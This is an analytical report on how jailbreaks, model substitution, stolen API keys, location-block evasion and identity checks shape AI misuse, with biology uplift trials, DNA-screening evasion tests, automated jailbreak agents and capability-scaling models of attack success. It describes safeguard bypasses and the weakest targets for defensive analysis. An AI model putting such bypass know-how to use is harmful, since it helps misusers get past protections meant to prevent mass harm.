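Choosing among published jailbreaks used to take some skill, because many are out of date or work on only a few models. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates the choice and reports average success rates as high as 97% across 15 open-weight models. The result does not carry over directly to hosted models, where classifiers and account bans can interrupt the program while it is still learning which jailbreaks work.

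### Choosing the weakest model

Misusers can also avoid a high jailbreaking cost by switching to a less defended model. If a task needs only moderate ability, a developer that raises the cost of jailbreaking its own model from $300 to $30,000 may just send misusers to another company.

One of the cases that Anthropic uncovered in 2026 followed this pattern. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes researchers on a state-backed grant who were trying to make a virus more dangerous, in work intended for a military research institute. Claude's safeguards blocked their most sensitive requests as designed, but the platform they were using sent those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

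Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an obvious candidate for such a substitute. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that this Chinese open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. Reusing one short, unchanged piece of text raised compliance to as much as 99.4%, and the method worked in every domain they tested. A buyer or regulator who looked only at the direct requests would have rated the model among the safest available.

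Weak safeguards are of little use to a misuser if the model can't do the work. In July 2026, Kimi K3, the previous version, still couldn't do some of that work. In a joint American and British evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards did allow it to help develop software exploits, so a misuser could have used it for that, within the limits of its ability.

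The next version was more capable. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that on 24 October Moonshot announced it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters it planned to publish. The model still performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), though neither completed the hardest one. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), no open-weight model had reached this level before. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The new results suggest that this gap has stayed about the same since July, while the hacking ability that anyone can download has grown.

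A misuser who needs the abilities of the very best model would therefore have to wait several months for a substitute, while anyone whose task was already possible with last spring's best models can download one now. These estimates cover only cyber tasks, and the delay may differ in other domains.

Trying several models also risks detection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which a refused attacker may give up, attract attention or find a model that breaks. If each developer had an independent 30% chance of catching an attacker before they moved on, someone who tried four models would have a 76% chance of being caught at least once. But a misuser who has read about the tests can start with the weakest model and never encounter the better safeguards.

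### What bans, identity checks and police reports add

The price of an attack also includes the chance of being caught. As a rough model, a misuser will try if

V·s > C + d·L

where V is what success is worth to them, s the chance of succeeding, C the cost of the attack, d the chance of being caught and L what they would lose. Take someone who thinks that an attack costing $200 carries a 2% risk of arrest, and who would pay $100,000 to avoid being arrested. The risk adds $2,000 to the price, ten times the cost of the attack itself.

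If the developer only bans accounts, L is the cost of a new account. An identity check increases L because it makes a ban harder to evade and gives the police a name. The check should deter casual misusers most, because they want little from the model and have a lot to lose. It will do much less to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, or an employee of a state that won't prosecute them. The developer has almost no chance of detecting people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, so d is close to zero for them.

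Skilled misusers also find ways around the checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal market in stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. A thief can sell a key or use it for computing that someone else pays for, and the activity appears to come from the rightful owner. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a key stolen during one break-in for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Each new account cost $10 in the invented example above, but it may cost almost nothing to someone with a supply of stolen keys.

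Stolen access is less dependable for a casual misuser. One group that Anthropic investigated advertised cheap access to Claude, but it secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and used its software to steal their login details. Attempts to steal access can also fail. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

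Location checks have similar limits. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that users in the five biological cases got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, these users were researchers, and Anthropic responded by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards. A trained scientist can invent a convincing scientific purpose more easily than a novice can, so screening based on stated purpose is probably weakest against the people with the most relevant skills.

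Anthropic's investigators can count the accounts they ban, but not the people who never tried to misuse a model because they feared a ban or the police. This deterrent effect could be large, but investigators can't measure it from the misusers they catch.

### The misusers who were caught

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind it included suspected state groups, financially motivated criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Three of the cyber cases show the range:

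| Misuser | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage operation | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; AI rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about fifty organisations and searched for unknown flaws in security products |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Took about 140,000 records, some with political opinions, from a campaign platform |

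The hacktivist is hard to place in the comparison of budgets. RAND ranks attackers partly by how many people are involved, but Anthropic found single operators attacking many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement. By September 2026, it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. A determined individual with a capable model can therefore do some of the work that the table assigns to a skilled group.

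Outside cyber crime, Basu describes a team in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Within hours of an apparently failed test, the team asked Claude what had gone wrong. In Mali, one consultant relied on Claude for most of the engineering of a surveillance system for 25 million phones. Much of this work is programming, sorting data and fixing errors, which are ordinary tasks when seen one at a time. Some of it may not have needed a jailbreak, in which case the cost of one would not have limited it.

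All but one of the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an attempt to copy the abilities of a model in its strongest class, Fable and Mythos. This pattern would be expected if misusers substitute less protected models, since Fable and Mythos models have stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. But Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so misusers had less than three months of the period to use it. Anthropic's count also excludes any misuse it failed to detect.

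These cases are a poor guide to who misuses AI most often. Anthropic writes that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They would not include, for example, a teenager who asks for something terrible and gives up after a refusal.

There is some evidence that more casual users, without special skill, ask about poisons and sometimes get accurate answers. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". Asking about a poison is not evidence of a plan to use it, and curiosity probably explains many of these questions.

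The same article describes tests in which researchers at the technology company Cisco drew information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. A casual misuser has time for five turns, but getting some information is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak or completing a project.

### Most of the people, but less of the harm

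One reading of this evidence is that safeguards stop most of the people who would try to misuse a model. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all direct requests, so someone who asks plainly and then gives up usually gets nothing. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, only 26% of participants had any success, although they had signed up to break the models. The other reading is that safeguards mainly stop people who were not dangerous, because people persistent enough to carry out an attack are also persistent enough to copy a jailbreak, steal a key or change models.

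Both can be true at once. The next table describes 1,000 hypothetical would-be misusers, and all of its numbers are invented. It excludes states, which have other sources of help.

| | People | Share stopped | Added chance of serious harm per person helped | Expected added attacks without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 950 | 99% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
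| Determined individuals | 45 | 60% | 1% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Skilled groups | 5 | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| All | 1,000 | 97% | | 1.05 | 0.63 |

If each skilled group counts as one misuser, the safeguards stop 97% of misusers but prevent only 40% of expected attacks. About two thirds of that reduction comes from the 45 determined individuals, who are numerous enough to affect the total and can still be stopped. The safeguards have almost no effect on the five skilled groups, which account for most of the remaining risk.

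Safeguards would prevent 53% of the expected attacks if they stopped 90% of determined individuals instead of 60%, and 18% if they stopped only 10%. Even in the 10% case they would still turn away 95% of the people, so a developer that measures its success by the number of people it refuses would hardly notice the difference.

Which of the two readings is right therefore depends mostly on the determined individual with little skill. For a task that only the best-defended models can do, the price of a jailbreak is near or above what this person can spend, and every attempt risks a ban or a report to the police. In that case the first reading is roughly right, as long as nobody shares a working jailbreak. Once a less well-defended model like Kimi K3.1 Pro can do the same task, this person can jailbreak it by copying a short text, and the safeguards on better-defended models stop mainly the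 people who don't look for an alternative. AISI estimated in July that this change takes 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks.

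## Biological misuse: from a broken safeguard to added ability to do harm

Stopping most misusers may not be enough in biology. Safeguards that turn away 97% of would-be fraudsters work well because the harm from fraud is spread over many small crimes. Very few people would try to start an epidemic, but a single success could kill more people than all other misuse combined. The risk therefore depends on whether breaking a safeguard would make any of these few people more dangerous.

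Past events are little help in estimating this risk. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific background develop biological weapons. No major biological attack with AI help is publicly known since then, but by the rule of three, 19 months without one is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of nearly two a year.

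### The chain from jailbreak to harm

With no attacks to count, an analyst has to estimate the risk from its parts. A jailbreak leads to mass harm only if someone tries, gets past the safeguards, gets useful help, succeeds in practice and causes harm on a large scale. The expected number of large attacks is the product:

attacks per year = people who try × P(past the safeguards) × P(useful help) × P(success in practice) × P(large harm)

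Each probability applies only to people who completed the earlier steps. "Success in practice" counts only the chance that the model adds, since someone who would have succeeded with textbooks alone is not an extra risk. All the values in the table are invented. Together they give 0.001 attacks a year, or one every thousand years. If such an attack killed a million people, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year.

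| Link | Invented value | Attacks per year if ten times lower | Attacks per year if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Get past the safeguards | 10% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Get useful help | 20% | 0.0001 | 0.005 (the value can't exceed 100%) |
| Succeed in practice because of it | 5% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Cause large harm | 10% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

A tenfold cut in any link reduces the total risk tenfold, whether it comes from a better classifier or a stricter supplier of laboratory materials. If 10% of attackers already get past the safeguards, removing the safeguards altogether multiplies the risk by only ten. A developer can use this limit to calculate the most its safeguards could be reducing the risk.

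The multiplication assumes that everyone has the average chance of success at each step. Suppose instead that half of the ten people could neither break a safeguard nor succeed in a laboratory, while the other half had a 20% chance of breaking the safeguard and a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory. The averages would still be 10% and 5%, but the total would double to 0.002 because the same people are better at both.

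The second link also has to include every model that could give the same help. If half of the people stopped by the best-defended model found an equally good answer elsewhere, 55% would get through in total. The safeguards would then lower the risk from 0.01 to 0.0055, a cut of 45% instead of 90%.

The first link is perhaps the least certain. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically favoured technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt over sophisticated innovation, and that many expected AI threats remain hypothetical. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) similarly urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Both arguments suggest that biological attempts would be few, but it is hard to estimate how few.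 An outside observer could hardly tell one attempt a year from ten, yet that difference changes the total as much as a tenfold improvement in safeguards.

### What models add on paper

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from having the model. Trials of uplift mostly concern the third and fourth links, and the simplest ask people to write a plan. In one, the UK AI Security Institute had non-experts write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

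Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so odds 4.7 times as high mean a smaller increase in the success rate. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 34% of the model users would have done so, or 3.4 times the share. If half of the internet group had succeeded, 82% of the model users would have, which is less than twice the share. The effect is large in either case. A protocol counted as feasible if it lacked nothing essential, whether or not the person who wrote it could follow it. The Institute checked its scoring by carrying out some of the protocols in a laboratory.

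Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage on harder computer-based work in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices problems from eight sets of biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts without models, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. The trial included only ten people without a scientific background, who alternated between the two conditions, and 47 with one, most of whom did a single task. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full ability.

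Developers have run few trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or a version of Claude without safeguards.

Anthropic's later trials used more highly trained people. In one it reported in April 2026, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards averaged 4.3 critical failures, while ten using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. At least one person in each group had only two, but nobody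 wrote a complete protocol.

Reducing errors by a third may not have added any risk here, because a protocol with four fatal errors fails just as surely as one with seven. This kind of progress becomes dangerous only when the last errors disappear, and the chance of success could then rise quickly. A real attacker could also keep correcting the plan for months, well beyond the 16-hour limit.

Two months later, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, mostly in a version without safeguards. Five three-person teams of non-experts tried to plan a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquiring and producing what they would need, and every plan had critical gaps. A separate exercise on protecting crops paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams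 with a specialist. The teams spent 16 hours on plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No comparison group worked without the model, so the time saved is a judgement. Still, the result suggests that a model can largely replace specialist knowledge for someone who already understands the field.

### What happened in the laboratory

According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far of whether such an advantage helps beginners do laboratory work. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random,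 could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus, using harmless materials. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further through the individual steps of most tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

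That interval is consistent with quite different levels of risk. If a novice had a 2% chance of succeeding without a model, multiplying it by 1.4 would add 0.8 percentage points, while multiplying it by 2.6 would add 3.2, four times as much. At the lower end of the interval, models would slightly reduce the novice's chances.

Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to support a firmer conclusion. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, so it would have missed a real effect of that size about two times in three. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey in which 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the outcome. Hong and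 colleagues cite this companion study's forecasts as 12% without models and 27% with them. The forecasters expected more people to succeed overall, and a much larger effect from the models, than the trial found.

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't tell when an answer is wrong, and that some bench skills are easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. But the UK AI Security Institute has reported that novices in its internal studies who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Neither finding establishes cause and effect, since someone whose experiment is going well may have more to ask about.

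A later analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND attributes more of the participants' failures to the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks showed about one core task that began with planning on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the model group had chosen the right materials but only 12 of them had then succeeded, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had used the wrong materials at the bench. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

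If all 60 people who started the task had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished it instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well were likely also more careful at the bench, and it covers only one of three core tasks. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and handle badly worded questions better. The trial's main result is therefore a poor guide to how much a current model would help a novice.

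### Which trials measure the effect of a jailbreak

A successful jailbreak gives an attacker roughly what a model without safeguards would give. The Anthropic trials described above removed the safeguards, and Hong and colleagues used models with no safety classifiers running. Their results therefore estimate how much help a jailbreak would give, apart from any loss of quality it causes. Getting past the safeguards was not enough in the laboratory trial, where people who could use the best models of mid-2025 with no classifiers running completed the core work about as rarely as people who could not.

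Zhang, Knight and colleagues left the usual safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. The safeguards may have been weak, or the questions may have looked like ordinary science, as most of them were. Either way, a jailbreak would have added little to what these participants already had. In the chain, their chance of getting past the safeguards was close to 100%. A developer could lower the risk with stricter classifiers only if it was willing to refuse many legitimate biologists too.

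Safeguards can also be missing by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, so no attack was needed to get past them. The curve of jailbreak success against the number of attempts can't reveal such a gap, because testers measure it on a system with its defences switched on.

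### Whether hands-on skill still protects

Researchers disagree about how much protection is left once a model can write a correct plan. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that "tacit knowledge", or know-how that is hard to write down, covers very different skills. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and that critics overstate the barrier by treating both kinds as one.

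As evidence that the basic skills are common, Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering biological systems. These figures support their claim, but if hundreds of thousands of people already have the skills and biological attacks are still extremely rare, something else must be limiting the number of attacks. Perhaps almost nobody wants to carry one out, in which case better models would change little. Or an attack may also require specialist judgement, which a good model might supply.

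The laboratory trial is the other side's best evidence, since about 94% of participants failed to complete the core work even with the equipment and materials provided. Hong and colleagues left out two further obstacles, obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. A trial that included them would presumably find lower success in both groups. Models have also been weakest on these obstacles so far, since Anthropic's non-expert teams got the least help with acquisition and production.

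Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, which provides a check that doesn't depend on any AI company. Anthropic has tested whether its models can design orders that would get past such screening and still work. Mythos Preview could do either but not reliably both. Mythos 5 did both for two of ten targets against at least one screening method, though Anthropic doubts that differences in this score are very informative about real-world success. Models have therefore begun to weaken screening as an obstacle, but they have not removed it.

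Automation could make manual skill less of a barrier to misuse. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological work, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a standard procedure. All three runs succeeded after the researchers showed the model its error messages and let it fix the errors. Someone still had to own the robot and prepare it. But an attacker who can use a robot needs less dexterity, and the remaining work is largely written work, which models excel at.

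The two sides are partly talking about different people. Lack of hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle for complete beginners in 2025, though wrong advice caused some of the failures that observers first blamed on clumsiness. Someone with a year or two of laboratory training has already overcome much of that obstacle and may well be missing accurate advice instead. The five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved researchers. None of the trials described here compared trained biologists' laboratory work with and without a model, so there is the least evidence about the group for whom a jailbreak might matter most.

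GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by someone who helped run the laboratory trial, recommends piloting designs for such expert trials now and running trials about every six months to check what benchmarks suggest. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether randomised trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. Paid volunteers may give up sooner than someone motivated by a cause, but they don't have to hide what they are doing.

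### How a first attack might happen

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to make the whole chain testable. A pre-mortem supposes that a disaster has happened and works backwards to its causes. The study examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

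Scenarios show that a sequence of events is possible, but a vivid one can seem more likely than it is, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Predictions are more useful as evidence because they can turn out wrong. However, most predictions about how an attack will happen can be checked only after one has happened, and a single attack would be a very small sample.

After a first attack, the most useful evidence about safeguards would be where the attacker got help. If the attacker broke a well-defended hosted model, that would confirm the fear behind the success curves. The danger would have come from outside those safeguards if the attacker used a downloaded model or asked innocent-looking questions that no safeguard was meant to block. The Belfer Center's focus on distributors and governments as well as developers fits this wider view, because a company can lower the chance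 that people get past its own safeguards but has little control over most other steps toward an attack.

### How much cost or delay would matter

A biological project needs equipment and materials, which the participants in the laboratory trial got free. Compared with those expenses, the few hundred dollars it costs to jailbreak a weakly defended model is minor for a determined individual. Even a jailbreak that cost more than this person's $10,000 budget might only delay the project, because someone patient could save up or wait for the price to fall.

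The trial gave participants 156 hours in the laboratory, and only 6% of them completed the core tasks. A seven-hour jailbreak, like the UK AI Security Institute's attack on one well-defended system, would add less than 5% to that time. The 100-hour attack on Anthropic's classifiers would add 64%. A safeguard therefore matters for this kind of misuser only if breaking it takes effort comparable to the laboratory work, or a skill that the person can't acquire along the way. Some hosted models may meet that standard. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1.

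A long project also gives the developer many chances to notice misuse. Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the trial. Suppose one in ten of an attacker's prompts is sensitive enough for monitoring to flag, and each of those 90 has a 1% chance of leading to a ban or a report. The attacker then has a 60% chance of being banned or reported before the project ends. At 5% per prompt, the chance is 99%. These figures assume a hosted model, independent chances and a jailbreak that doesn't hide the requests from the classifiers. If those assumptions hold, a safeguard that often fails on a single question could still interrupt a project that depends on months of advice.

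Safeguards on the best models can't protect for ever, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling and some developers will release theirs without protection. The UK AI Security Institute describes the time gained as an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can prepare for the ability to spread. Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how long the preparation takes. Return to the invented chain, with 0.01 attacks a year without safeguards and 0.001 with them, and suppose that better screening and medical defences will be ready two years after a dangerous ability first appears:

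| Time before an equally able, unprotected model appears | Expected attacks in the two years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | |
| 6 months | 0.0155 | 22% |
| 1 year | 0.011 | 45% |
| 2 years | 0.002 | 90% |

If the lag in biology is similar to the four to seven months that the Institute estimated for cyber tasks, the six-month row is the closest match. A six-month delay is worthwhile because it would prevent 4,500 deaths on average if each attack killed a million people. But the delay gives most of the possible benefit only if the other defences are also ready in about six months.

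## How more capable models change attack and defence

A success curve describes one model under one attack, but AI companies replace their models every few months. A developer planning safeguards for next year's model needs to know which parts of the curve will change, and a short test may not show this. The table compares the earlier example, in which request difficulty follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, with two hypothetical successors.

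| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | Attempts per request for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 9% | 74% | 370,000 |
| Successor with every p ten times lower | 0.9% | 40% | 3.7 million |
| Successor with more very hard requests (α = 0.3) | 7% | 63% | 17 million |

The successor that lowers the chance of a jailbreak uniformly across requests would seem much safer than the other to a tester who tried each request once. But an attacker who wants nearly every answer would need less than a quarter as many attempts to break it as to break the other successor.

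As models become more capable, their resistance to jailbreaks changes, but they also write better attacks and give better answers once jailbroken.

### When attackers improve as well

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of models in which one model attacked the other. The 22 attackers were open-weight models whose refusal training the researchers had removed. The 29 targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o3. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, using four published methods, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful method. They measured capability by MMLU-Pro score, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to engineering.

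An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. Success against a given target fell steeply once the target scored higher than the attacker. For the typical target, the fitted relation is

logit(ASR) = 1.73·δ − 0.79

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) is the logarithm of the odds, and δ is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's. The same relation is easier to read in terms of odds:

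odds of a successful attack ≈ 0.45 × (attacker's odds of a right exam answer ÷ target's odds)^1.73

An attack's success rate depends only on the ratio of the attacker's capability to the target's. If a misuser uses one model to attack another that is equally capable, the ratio is 1 and the attack succeeds on 31% of requests, however capable the two models are. The next table shows what happens when one side is ahead. It assumes that the odds of a right answer double every year, as they would if the best score rose from 80% to 89% in a year.

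| Attacker's model compared with the target | ASR within 25 attempts |
|---|---|
| Two years older | 4% |
| One year older | 12% |
| Six months older | 20% |
| Equally capable | 31% |
| One year newer | 60% |
| Two years newer | 83% |

A misuser who is always six months behind would therefore succeed on 20% of requests every year. Progress in AI does not lower that figure unless the lag grows, but it does make old models easier to attack. A model that resists today's attackers may fail against next year's, especially if its weights are open. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that companies retest the systems they already run whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears.

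The formula from Panfilov and colleagues predicts that an attacker who doesn't improve will succeed less often as models become more capable. They treat a human expert as a model with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. Such a person would succeed on 11% of requests to a model that scores 95% and on 0.7% of requests to one that scores 99%. This forecast is doubtful, because people learn new attacks and use software to find them, and an exam score is a poor measure of skill at jailbreaking. Government testers were still finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in 2026, some within hours.

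The relation is also loose for individual models. In a comparison that included every target, the relation explained an average of 64% of the variation in the logit of the success rate. Four early Llama models were far more resistant than their exam scores predicted, so the researchers left them out of the forecast. One possible reason for their resistance is that Meta's Llama 2 models refuse many requests, including some harmless ones. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

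The formula is also less reliable when exam scores are near 100%. If a target model's score rises from 98% to 99%, its errors halve and the formula predicts 70% lower odds of a successful attack. A few badly written exam questions could produce or hide that one-point rise. Better attack methods also shift the whole curve, and success rates vary with the type of request. In a second test, which used requests about catastrophic harm, every attacker succeeded more often than on HarmBench, though stronger attackers still did better.

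Jailbreak success correlated more closely with the attacking models' scores in social sciences such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that jailbreaking depends partly on persuasion, but the data can't prove it, because models that are good at one subject tend to be good at all of them. If persuasion does matter, a developer that tests a new model only for dangerous knowledge of chemistry or biology could overlook how much the model helps people jailbreak other models.

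An attacking model also reduces the misuser's work. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave instructions to four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and let them attack nine widely used models without supervision. They report an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests, and conclude that jailbreaking has become inexpensive and accessible to non-experts. That percentage equals 68 out of 70, which suggests that a request counted as a success if the attack worked for at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target. If so, a misuser with a single attacker and a single target should expect a lower rate.

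A weaker model can be a more effective attacker than a stronger one on the same budget. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* compares two Claude models at writing attack queries, and assumes that the stronger one costs 10 to 100 times as much per query. In one example, the weaker model found a more effective query for the same money because it could make ten times as many attempts.

### How good the stolen answers are

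A jailbreak can lower the quality of a model's answers, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. This once gave defenders some comfort, since an attacker who needed a complicated jailbreak to get past the classifiers might get only poor answers.

Jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions under 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 percentage points).

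Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets after a jailbreak than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Someone who wants to misuse AI may therefore get better answers by jailbreaking the best model than by using an older model with no safeguards.

Jailbreaks reduce performance more on reasoning than on recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, because they compared only five sets of questions, which also differ in other ways. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training had an average loss of 40% under some of the same jailbreaks.

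Small losses of accuracy from a jailbreak can add up over a long project. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of a project's questions right, and the project needs 20 right answers in a row. The chance of getting them all is 12%. If a jailbreak causes a 7.7% relative loss, accuracy falls to 83% and the chance to 2.4%. This calculation exaggerates the protection because it assumes that errors are independent and that the misuser never notices one. Still, results on single exam questions may understate how much a jailbreak reduces a model's usefulness for long projects.

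Attackers can also choose the jailbreak with the lowest tax. Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current classifiers, regardless of how much they reduced accuracy. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that took hundreds of thousands of queries to develop, got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on three models and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Its more evasive versions did not damage the answers more than the others did. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

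The study may understate the loss in one respect. For each jailbreak and set of questions, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the one that produced the most accurate answers. They could identify it because they had an answer key. Someone misusing a model without one would have to guess which way of asking works best.

### Whether capability protects a model

The UK AI Security Institute has found no strong evidence that more capable models resist jailbreaks better without extra work by their developers, even though they should be better at recognising what a request is for. It compared leading models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in Gray Swan's public competition of spring 2025. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² =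 0.097).

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes the competition, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in resistance. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on benchmarks, but its resistance did not improve to match. The attacks in the final collection broke most of the 19 models on nearly every type of task within 10 to 100 attempts.

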